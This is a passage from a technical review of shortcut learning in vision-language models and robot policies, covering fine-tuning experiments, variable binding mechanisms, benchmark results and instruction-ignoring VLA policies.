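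For fine-tuning, Chodavarapu placed each of the three answers after the question and calculated a score s for it, which is the average log-probability of the tokens. The loss for a question is

L = −s⁺ + 0.25 · Σ_k max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s_k) − 0.3 · log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) )

where s⁺ is the score of the correct answer, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the wrong ones. The term −s⁺ is ordinary training on the correct answer. The sum adds a penalty unless the correct answer beats each wrong one by at least 0.5, and the logarithm rewards the model for giving the correct answer a larger share of the total.

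The original program averaged the loss over the whole sequence, including the placeholder tokens that mark where the image goes. The placeholders contain no information about the answer, but they took up 96.7% of the positions and accounted for 99.3% of the loss. Suppose the answer occupies three of a sequence's 600 positions. If the correct answer is better than a wrong one by 0.83 per answer token, the averages differ by only 0.83 × 3/600, or about 0.004.

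Chodavarapu measured an average difference of 0.004 with the original loss and 0.83 with the corrected loss, which averages over the answer tokens alone. With the original loss, the difference never came near the required 0.5, so the terms for the wrong answers gave the model almost no guidance.

CompHall's overall score did not reveal the mistake, since LLaVA-NeXT only went from 53.0% to 52.5% with the original loss. But the model now answered 99.2% of the 500 part-whole questions correctly without the picture, so it had learned the text cue almost perfectly. Its accuracy on counting questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, fell from 63.1% to 12.6%.

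Even with the corrected loss, the hard negatives added nothing measurable to LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CompHall. Training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3%, and the full loss gave 51.5%. The study has no such comparison for LLaVA-NeXT, which gained much more from fine-tuning, so we don't know whether those gains depend on the hard negatives.

### One procedure, three outcomes

All the fine-tuning results from here on use the corrected loss, and most are averages over three training runs. On CompHall's spatial questions, the same training had very different effects:

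| Model | Real picture | Grey picture | Contribution of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 41.2% | 32.4% | 8.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, after | 47.3% | 48.0% | −0.7 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT, before | 44.6% | 35.1% | 9.5 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT, after | 59.2% | 43.7% | 15.5 points |
| Idefics2, before | 42.6% | 46.6% | −4.0 points |
| Idefics2, after | 39.4% | 41.2% | −1.8 points |

(The "before" scores differ from those in the earlier table, mainly because Chodavarapu worded the prompt differently here. For LLaVA-1.5 the difference is large: with the real picture, it scored 28.4% with the first prompt and 41.2% with this one.)

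Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 6 points with the picture and by almost 16 points without it, and the picture no longer contributed anything. An ordinary test would record only the 6-point rise and count it as progress. One possible cue is that the program always lists the correct answer with its opposite, while the third option has no opposite in the list. Ruling out the third option and guessing between the other two would give the right answer 50% of the time, close to LLaVA-1.5's 48.0%. The study did not test whether the model used this cue.

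LLaVA-NeXT also got better at answering without the picture, but it improved more with the picture. Its accuracy on the whole test rose by 6.9 points, to 59.8%. LLaVA-1.5's overall gain of 2.6 points was not statistically significant, and Idefics2 stayed at about 52%.

The same generator produced CompHall's training and test questions, so a model could improve by learning the generator's patterns. Chodavarapu therefore also tested the models on 555 two-option questions about spatial relations from CV-Bench, after removing those whose pictures appear in CompHall. The table gives the average accuracy across both orders of the options. The last column is calculated from that average and the share of answers that stayed the same.

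| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right in both orders, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 45% / 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 49% / 80% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 47% / 52% |

The LLaVA models stayed close to 50% on these questions without the picture, so their gains can't come from text cues alone.

### What the controls rule out

Reversing the options checks whether a model has merely changed which position it prefers when unsure. A model that always picks option A scores 50% when averaged over both orders, however the benchmark arranges its answers. Reversing the order changed the results for two of the three models. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 60.0% to 66.7% in CV-Bench's own order, but went from 55.1% to 54.9% in the reversed order. Idefics2 barely improved in the original order, from 68.5% to 69.3%, but rose from 59.1% to 70.4% in the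 reversed one. A study that used only the original order would have overestimated the benefit for LLaVA-1.5 and underestimated it for Idefics2.

Fine-tuning might also help simply by getting a model used to short answers and multiple-choice questions. If so, any type of question should work. Chodavarapu trained one set of models on colour, counting and part-whole questions, and another on spatial questions alone, then measured the gain on CV-Bench's spatial relations:

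| Model | Trained on other types | Trained on spatial questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.0 points | +6.9 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | +3.3 points | +24.3 points |
| Idefics2 | +2.3 points | +4.9 points |

For the LLaVA models, the gain clearly depends on spatial training questions. For Idefics2, training on the other question types produced almost half as much gain as spatial training, so familiarity with the format may explain a good part of its improvement. The LLaVA models also improved on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset that CompHall does not use. Spatial training even improved counting by about 4 points in LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, which training on all the question types together had not done.

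The remaining alternative is that the models learned what a few particular words look like in a picture, since CompHall and CV-Bench both ask about left, right, above and below. To test this, Chodavarapu trained the LLaVA models only on questions whose correct answer was left or right, so that "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on CV-Bench questions about above and below still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, 66% of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. Training on just the 158 above and below questions raised its accuracy on left and right from 61.0% to 78.2%, 64% of the full gain. LLaVA-1.5 gained only 2.6 and 3.9 points in the same tests.

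About two thirds of LLaVA-NeXT's gain therefore doesn't depend on a word having been a correct answer in training. The model had already learned all four words before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on one pair apparently taught it something about reading positions that also worked for the other pair.

On CompHall, however, these models did not improve on the held-out words. LLaVA-NeXT trained on left and right scored 41.5% on above and below, down from 46.3% before training, though there were only 41 such questions. Chodavarapu suggests that the models had learned to reject words that were always wrong in training. This shortcut hurts accuracy on CompHall, where "above" competes with "left", but can't affect CV-Bench, where the options are "above" and "below". If this explanation is right, LLaVA-NeXT learned both a transferable skill, which showed on CV-Bench, and a shortcut, which showed on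 CompHall, from the same questions.

### True, false and yes

The gains mostly disappeared when the models had to judge statements as true or false. On 1,218 statements about spatial relations from a benchmark called VSR, spatial training raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 61.7% to 64.8% and left that of the other two models unchanged. Training on all question types lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 3 points. After this training, LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to more than 90% of the statements, whichever option came first, although only 51.4% are true.

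LLaVA-1.5 also began answering "yes" too often on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Half the correct answers are "yes". On the hardest version, the share of "yes" answers rose from 43.0% to 61.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.0%. Training on correct answers alone raised the share to 58.8%, so the terms for the wrong answers were not the cause. A more likely cause is that every CompHall question is about objects that are in the picture, so a model never learns from questions about absent objects. Chodavarapu did not run POPE on the other two models.

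The procedure taught LLaVA-1.5 mainly shortcuts, with a small gain elsewhere, and taught LLaVA-NeXT a skill that transferred to new pictures and partly to new words. The three models differ in too many ways to explain the different results. Nobody checked the CompHall questions by hand, so some may be faulty. InternVL3, one of the newer models, scored about 90% on CV-Bench's spatial relations without this training, but only about 41% on CompHall's spatial questions.

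### Pointing before answering

The form of the answer also affects which solution a model learns. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model of similar size, to detect whether a crowded picture of coloured letters contained a particular one, such as a blue H. One version answered directly, while the other first gave the coordinates, letter and colour of one object after another.

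The training targets paired each colour with a single letter, much like the diagonal dataset of red circles and blue squares. The test used new pairings and up to 50 copies of the target instead of one. Both versions were nearly perfect with a single target, but only the pointing version did well with more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a regularity in the training pictures rather than how to search. In a counting task with at most ten objects in training, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing version generalised well.

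Like the step-by-step models that Pruthi and colleagues trained, the pointing version had to get intermediate results right, which leaves less room for a shortcut. Its training answers also had to include the position, colour and shape of objects, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a broad range of tasks.

A model can write coordinates without using them. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) replaced the coordinates with random ones while several existing models were generating their answers, and accuracy on spatial questions changed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model themselves, coordinates improved counting by about 3 points but gave no significant benefit on spatial relations. They conclude that coordinates help mainly when words can't easily single out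 an object. When the task was to trace tangled wires, a model that reasoned with coordinates scored 69.3% and one that reasoned in words scored 24.4%, but words worked better once the wires had labels.

### Where larger models stand in 2026

Larger current models make fewer binding errors than the models in Chodavarapu's study, but they still make some. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested binding directly with 9,580 questions about photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. A typical question is "What colour is the leftmost car?" A model that answers with the colour of another car has recognised a colour correctly but attached it to the wrong object.

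| Model | Accuracy | Answers taken from the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |

About 80% of these errors came from a neighbouring object. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbours compete inside the model. The figure is less striking than it looks, because most groups have only three objects, and a wrong object chosen at random would be a neighbour roughly 60% of the time.

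Cropping the picture around the target reduced LLaVA-1.5's binding errors from 34.3% to 15.2% on a subset of the questions, but slightly increased them for Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemini. The benchmark covers only colours, and Alibaba and Google have since released newer models.

The strongest models clearly use their visual input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 53.6% with the images or other media and 6.6% without them. Over three attempts without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Most of these successes were therefore lucky guesses, which a single attempt could not have shown.

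Yan and colleagues built a harder test, BrickVision, from pictures of scattered piles of toy bricks that are difficult to describe in words. The tasks include finding two identical piles and finding the one pile without a duplicate. To answer, a model must keep track of which features belong to which pile, but it mostly doesn't need to name relations such as left and right.

| Model | BrickVision overall | Counting bricks |
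|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 15.2% |

The counting task includes questions such as how many 2×4 bricks have a 1×1 brick directly on top of them. The model has to combine two brick sizes with a spatial relation, and even GPT-6 Astra was right only a quarter of the time. But when Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on similar computer-generated scenes, it answered 95.3% of the counting questions correctly if it reasoned with coordinates, 66.4% if it reasoned in words, and 16.0% if it answered directly.

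## When training on images removes a shortcut in text

After fine-tuning on pictures and questions, LLaVA-1.5 no longer benefited from seeing the picture. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on pictures instead improved performance on a text-only task. A small transformer had learned the task by a shortcut that failed on long inputs. After further training that included pictures, it solved the text version by a more general method, and its accuracy on long inputs rose from 37.2% to 69.5%.

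### From a colour to an item

Each prompt in the task has three parts:

- a context, such as "red circle, green triangle"
- a list of associations, such as "the circle is item a, the triangle is item b"
- a query, such as "red"

The correct answer is item a. To find it, the model has to use the context to get from red to the circle, and then the associations to get from the circle to item a. The actual prompts use codes for 216 colours and 216 shapes instead of English words. In the picture version, pictures of the coloured shapes replace the context, while the associations and the query remain text.

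Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on text prompts with two to eight objects, shuffling both lists. The model reached perfect accuracy on prompts of this length. On longer prompts, with up to 32 objects, it averaged 37.2%, well above guessing, which would give 11% for nine objects and 3% for 32. The test resembles SCAN's long commands more than its "jump" test, because the difficulty comes from the length of the prompt and not from new combinations of colour and shape.

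### Counting pairs or matching content

A model can link the colour to the item in two ways. One is positional binding, which uses a pair's place in the context. Red and the circle are both in the first pair. Since item a goes with the circle, the network marks item a with "first pair" too. It then answers the query with the item that has the same mark as red, without having to record that the circle is red.

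Symbolic binding uses the content. For example, the network can add "red" to its vector for the circle, pass it on to item a, and then look for the item marked "red".

Positional and symbolic binding are both always right on prompts with up to eight objects, because each place in the context belongs to exactly one pair. Shuffling the pairs doesn't favour either method, since a model can count them in any order. But in a prompt with 20 objects, positional binding needs a mark for the seventeenth pair, and training never adjusted the weights for one. Symbolic binding has less trouble with length because a colour always stands directly before its shape, so attaching one to the other works the same way in the seventeenth pair as in the second.

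Buzeta and colleagues found three circuits in their trained models, one positional and two symbolic. For the example above, the network compares these marks:

| Circuit | Mark for the query "red" | Mark for item a |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | First pair, where red occurs | First pair, where the circle occurs |
| Symbolic, with colour as the key | Red | Red, passed on from the circle in the context |
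| Symbolic, with shape as the key | Circle, the shape marked "red" in the context | Circle, the shape next to item a |

To trace these circuits, they blocked attention between chosen pairs of tokens, so that the network could not move information between them, and measured how far accuracy fell. They also trained small linear classifiers, called probes, to read colours, shapes and positions from the vectors of single tokens. The probes could read positions in the models trained only on text, but they could read a shape's colour from the shape's own vector only in the models trained on images.

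Positional binding links colours to shapes correctly, even in new combinations, as long as the list is short. It is a less crude shortcut than the colour rule, which depends on a cue that merely happened to correlate with the answer.

### Swapping activations between two texts

The activation of a token is the vector that the network computes for it at a given layer. To find out what an activation contributes, researchers can replace it with one from a different input and see how the answer changes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts for this purpose, in which each kind of binding leads to a different answer:

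1. The first text states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. It then asks what Tim loves, and the model answers "tea".
2. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. It asks what Ann loves, and the model answers "pie". The researchers save the activation of the last token, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.
3. They run the first text again, but insert the saved activation at the same layer.

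The new answer depends on what the saved activation contained:

| Content of the saved activation | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The position "second pair" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

The pointer belongs to a third method, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call reflexive. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" its vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore can't find Tim by looking for a name marked "tea" and needs another way to refer to him.

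An activation that already contained the answer "pie" would produce the same result as a pointer to it, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to make its answer "cod", a word that does not occur in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they swapped activations at the original layer, but it did when they swapped them one layer later. The activation at the original layer was therefore a pointer, and the first text contained no "cod" for it to point to.

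They applied the method to nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with two to 72 billion weights, and found a mixture of all three kinds of binding. With 20 groups of words in the text, a small Gemma model relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups near the right position. To describe the mixture, they gave each possible answer i the score

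Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here position selects group i_P, content selects i_L and the pointer selects i_R. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve, so the position term also raises the scores of groups near i_P. The curve's width σ depends on i_P, and the weights w_lex and w_ref can also vary from group to group. On one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the small Gemma model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that allowed only group i_P as the answer had a similarity of 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

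Buzeta and colleagues used the same swaps on their own small models. They call matching by content "symbolic" because it also applies to pictures, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "lexical". The models trained only on text behaved almost entirely as positional binding predicts, and those trained on images behaved mostly as symbolic binding predicts.

### What happened in training

Buzeta and colleagues compared four kinds of model. Their appendix shows that the image-trained models went through several steps besides the pictures:

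1. They trained on text prompts with up to eight objects. The text-only model stops here.
2. They trained on the same prompts with 100 noise tokens between neighbouring pairs. Attention skips these tokens, so their only effect is to move the pairs further apart. The noise model stops here.
3. They trained on a simpler text task, naming the shape for a given colour or the colour for a given shape.
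4. They trained on the picture version with eight colours and 13 shapes. The image encoder stayed frozen, and a small network connected it to the transformer.
5. They trained on a mixture of 20% picture prompts and 80% text prompts.
6. They trained on text alone, with all 216 colours and shapes.

The fourth kind of model had a second round of noise training after step 6. The results below are for text prompts with more than eight objects. Buzeta and colleagues give the standard errors in a workshop version of the paper.

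| Model | Accuracy on longer prompts | Standard error | Main kind of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 | Positional |
| Text, then noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 | Positional, with some symbolic |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 | Symbolic |
| Images, then text, then noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 | Symbolic |

According to the paper, no training prompt contained more than eight objects. The model kept using symbolic binding after the return to text in steps 5 and 6, even though positional binding would have worked there too. Once a model has a method that gets every training prompt right, the loss does little to push it toward another.

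### Did the pictures cause the change?

Training with pictures might help simply because pictures make the input longer. An encoder that divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid produces 196 tokens, so the transformer must handle positions that never occur in short text prompts. The noise tokens controlled for this. With 100 of them between neighbouring pairs, eight pairs span about 700 positions, while 32 pairs without noise occupy 64.

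Noise training raised accuracy by about 20 points, to 57.5%, so part of the original failure probably came from unfamiliar positions. The image-trained models scored higher, at 69.5%, but this 12-point difference is weak evidence. It is only about 1.6 times its standard error even if all the runs are treated as independent, which they aren't, because the image runs all started from the same four text models. The gap is much clearer between the two models that finished with noise training, which scored 57.5% and 83.6%.

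The noise was also very regular, with always 100 tokens between pairs, so a model could still count the pairs, and training put little pressure on it to stop. Gaps of random length would have been a harder test of whether training on text alone can remove positional binding.

The image-trained models also received more text training than the text-only models, both before and after the pictures, and the paper reports no control model that received the same text training without the pictures. More practice on the original task would perhaps have changed little, since Buzeta and colleagues had already continued training until accuracy on held-out prompts stopped improving. But step 3 used a different task, which rewards a model for naming the circle when the query is "red". This is half of what the circuit with shape as the key does, so the step might have moved the models towards symbolic binding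 before they saw any pictures. The workshop version leaves open whether artificial variation in text could have the same effect as pictures.

Buzeta and colleagues attribute the change to translation invariance, which means that moving an object within a picture does not change what it is. A red circle can appear anywhere, and its position carries no information about the answer. They argue that positional binding is therefore ineffective for pictures, and that the model has to match by content.

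This explanation is incomplete. Training also shuffled the pairs in the text prompts, so a pair's place in the list carried no information about the answer either. Positional binding worked because a place in the list identifies one pair within a prompt, and a place in a picture can identify one object in the same way. Places may be harder to use in pictures, because shapes scattered over a canvas have no order like that of pairs in a list, and one shape can cover several patches. A patch on the red circle may also already link the colour and the shape, whereas in text the model has to link two separate tokens.

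The paper is unclear about whether the objects in its picture version have a countable order. Its formula lists one image per object, which would give them one, but the paper also emphasises that images have no standard order. A direct test would be to draw each object in a fixed cell of a grid, always filled from left to right. If models trained on these pictures still switched to symbolic binding, free placement would not be the cause.

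Buzeta and colleagues used a ResNet and two vision transformers, ViT and DINOv3, with four random seeds each. They left out one of the twelve runs because its training failed to settle. In the other eleven, the swaps pointed to symbolic binding. Only the ResNet is convolutional, so applying the same filters across the whole picture can't be necessary for symbolic binding. Each model learned one of two symbolic circuits, and which one varied with both the seed and the encoder. Training with pictures seems to have led the models to pass on content, but not to have determined whether that content was the colour or the shape.

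Later abstracts of *Seeing to Generalize* give a more qualified explanation of the cause. One attributes the change to translation invariance and "other encoder-level inductive biases", meaning other built-in tendencies of the image encoders. Another attributes it to translation invariance only "in part".

### Qwen with and without vision

The small experiment was an attempt to explain something Buzeta and colleagues had noticed in released models. They had compared three generations of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, with the vision-language versions of the same models, using only text questions. In direct retrieval, the prompt states where many people live and asks for one person's city. Indirect retrieval adds a list of the foods those people like and asks, for example, where the person who likes oranges lives. The longest prompts have 400 statements in each list.

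Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% on a text retrieval task and its vision version scored 76.0%, according to the paper's introduction. The workshop version by Buzeta and colleagues has lower scores for indirect retrieval, averaged over all prompt lengths, but a similar gap for Qwen 3. Each ratio in the table is the symbolic effect divided by the positional effect, measured by swapping activations at the layer where swapping has the strongest effect.

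| Generation | Indirect retrieval, text model | Indirect retrieval, vision version | Ratio, text model | Ratio, vision version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The vision version was substantially better only in Qwen 3, which was also the only generation where the ratio rose by a large amount. In Qwen 2, accuracy was almost the same with and without vision. Direct retrieval was already easy for the text models, and the vision versions improved on them by less than two points.

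Even the text models have ratios above 1, so none of them relies mainly on position. The ratio predicts accuracy poorly across generations. The vision version of Qwen 2.5 has a lower ratio than the text version of Qwen 2 but retrieves the right city more often, so something besides the kind of binding must affect these scores. Buzeta and colleagues have further evidence for a change in binding. They used probes to decode an object's colour from the vector for its shape, and could do so more accurately in the vision versions. A later abstract for *Seeing to Generalize* reports a similar shift in InternLM 3, which is outside the Qwen family.

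### Could extra text explain the gains?

The vision versions of Qwen were also trained on much more text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the connecting layer on 67 billion tokens, then all the weights on a further 2.1 trillion. Every stage of this later training included text without images, and the share of such text increased when the maximum input length rose from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The final stage used inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, whereas the last stage of Qwen3's own initial training used texts of up to 32,768 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

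Later training added still more text. One third of the 1.2 million supervised fine-tuning examples contained no images or video. The developers then trained the language model on text answers from a stronger model, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says this step significantly improved reasoning on text. They had used the same general method for Qwen3, so it isn't clear how much of the difference this step could explain.

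Buzeta and colleagues compared only finished models. Isolating the effect of images would require training Qwen3 on the same additional text, at the same lengths and with the same later training, but without the images. They report no such control, so the extra text remains a plausible explanation for much of the gain on retrieval. The longest retrieval prompts have 800 short statements, or roughly 5,000 tokens, which is well within the lengths Qwen3 had already trained on, but more training on long documents could still make a model better at finding facts in a list.

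Qwen 2.5 has the same problem. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists text without images as part of the model's multimodal training, along with a separate stage for long inputs.

### Losses in mathematics

Training on images can improve some text skills and worsen others. Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, compared three LLaVA models with the language models they were built on, using eight text-only tests. All three got significantly worse at GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and significantly better at CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

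The other results depended on the language model. LLaVA-1.6 has two versions that differ only in whether they are based on Vicuna or Mistral. The Vicuna version matched or beat the original Vicuna on most tests, but the Mistral version did worse than the original Mistral on every test except CommonsenseQA. Mistral was stronger to begin with, so its scores may have had more room to fall.

To understand the gains on CommonsenseQA, Ratzlaff and colleagues looked at 20 questions per model that only the multimodal version had answered correctly. Of these, 60% involved knowledge that a picture could convey, such as where cars usually travel at high speed. The multimodal models may have learned useful facts from pictures, whereas the small transformer in the retrieval experiment learned another way of linking the facts in its prompt.

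Earlier comparisons were also mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a 33-billion-parameter LLaVA trained without additional text scored 56.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59.0% for the Vicuna model it was built from. Adding text instructions to the training data raised its MMLU score to 58.6%, but lowered its score on a test of open-ended answers from 85.3 to 80.3. The largest LLaVA, with 70 billion parameters and text in its training data, scored two points higher on MMLU than its original language model.

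Developers now often include text in multimodal training to prevent the model from losing performance on text. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping mathematics, code and other text-only data. Ratzlaff and colleagues tried mixing some of the original language model's weights back into the multimodal one, which needs no further training. For the Mistral version of LLaVA, a proportion of 0.1 recovered most of the lost performance on text and improved the results on three of five visual tests.

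## Robot policies that ignore the instruction

Training on images weakened some text skills in LLaVA's language models. When developers train a similar model to control a robot, the loss can be more serious, because the robot may carry out a familiar task regardless of what the user asks for.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model on demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot doing a task correctly, often with a person steering it. Researchers also call the trained model a policy.

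In many VLAs, the language model's internal vectors go to an added network, the action expert, which produces a short sequence of movements at a time. It starts from random noise a₀ and turns it into movements in small steps. In training, a program mixes noise with a demonstrated sequence a₁ to get a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁, and the action loss is

‖v(a_t, t, C) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

where v is the action expert's output and C is what it receives from the language model. The loss is small when v points from the noise towards the demonstrated movements. It doesn't matter whether the useful information in C came from the image or from the words.

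### Two tables and two tasks

Suppose a robot works at a wooden table and a white table, each with a cup and a spoon on it. It has 100 demonstrations:

| | "Pick up the cup" | "Pick up the spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden table | 50 | 0 |
| White table | 0 | 50 |

A policy that follows the words fits all the demonstrations, but so does one that always picks up the cup at the wooden table and the spoon at the white one. This is the diagonal design again, with scenes and instructions in place of colours and shapes. Adding demonstrations for the two empty cells, the spoon at the wooden table and the cup at the white one, would force a policy to use the words, because at each table almost the same picture would go with two different movements and only the instruction could determine which was right. If only one cell were filled, the policy could still ignore the words at the other table.

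*APT* (2026) bounds how much a policy can gain from the instruction. Let H(ℓ | v) be the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the image v. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, leaving out the instruction raises the lowest possible loss by at most H(ℓ | v). In the example, H(ℓ | v) is zero. It would be 0.056 if 1% of the demonstrations at each table were of the other task, and 0.69 if half were. The bound doesn't apply directly to the squared error above, but there too, a policy can fit the data just as well without the instruction when the image determines it.

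### Policies without words

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with the instruction hidden and compared their success rates with those of ordinary policies to see how often policies ignore the instruction. All the tests were in simulation.

| Test | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
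| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | Almost 0% |

In the first three LIBERO suites, each scene has only one task, so the policy hardly needs the instruction. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks in the same scene, and a 9.8% success rate is about what a policy would get by choosing a task at random.

For SimplerEnv, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, then tested in simulated scenes that look different. The policy that received no instructions reached an action loss of 0.13 in training, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy. They call these losses comparable, but the first is over 60% higher, so the instructions did help to fit the data. Still, the training loss of 0.13 did not indicate that the policy would fail almost completely in the test. The experiment shows that a policy can learn the shortcut of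 ignoring instructions and that this shortcut fails, but it does not show that ordinary policies use it.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They tested released policies that had been trained with instructions. When they removed the instruction, average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. They then gave the policies new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 followed the new instruction in 13.2% of trials and carried out the scene's original training task in 60.9%. On one set of tasks, removing the object used in the training task doubled the three policies' average success, from 20% to 40%, so the difficulty of the new tasks may have contributed to the failures but can't fully explain them.

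Fang and colleagues also proposed a correction called counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which computes one action with the instruction and one without, then amplifies the difference between them. When a separately trained vision-only policy computed the action without the instruction, CAG raised π0.5's success rate on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%.

### The LangForce remedy

Lian and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, LangForce, works as follows:

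1. They add 64 trainable vectors, called queries, to the language model's input. The action expert receives only the model's output for these queries.
2. In one pass, the order is image, queries, instruction. The model processes its input from left to right, so the queries contain nothing from the instruction. The action expert learns from them which movements are likely given the image alone.
3. In the other pass, the order is image, instruction, queries. This trains the policy that the robot will use.
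4. An extra term in the loss rewards the model for increasing log p(ℓ | v, queries) − log p(ℓ | v), which measures how much the queries help to predict the instruction.

The idea is that if a movement was chosen because of the instruction, it should be possible to infer the instruction from the movement. But the model computes the queries in the extra term during the pass where they come before the instruction, so they depend only on the image and can't add any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may help training for some other reason, but the derivation in the paper doesn't explain why.

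LangForce raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the queries gave 57.5%, and using the two passes without the extra term gave 61.3%, so about half the gain doesn't depend on that term. Lian and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up green, blue and yellow blocks, then asked it for a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 2. With four kinds of vegetable that were all in the training data, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71.

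### How robot datasets tie tasks to scenes

Recording robots is slow, so an operator often repeats one task many times in the same place. Developers then pool recordings from many such projects. The best-known pool, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025) found that the images within each Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset vary far less than those in ordinary image collections, and that the sub-datasets barely overlap. They asked three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

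Xing and colleagues measure how closely an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, goes with the task. For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks or viewpoints, the normalised mutual information is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, freely combined, C is 8 and the measure falls to ⅓. The viewpoint still reveals which group of four tasks is possible, but a policy now needs the words to choose among them. Only overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link itself.

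To test the effect of overlap on a real robot arm, researchers fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the success rate was 20%. It rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, though these still did not show the first object from B or the second from A. Human raters no longer saw any sign of the shortcut, even though a policy could have learned the third task as an exception and kept using the viewpoint to choose between the other two. Using an image generator to show each demonstration from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

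More variety can also make generalisation worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

### New combinations of demonstrated skills

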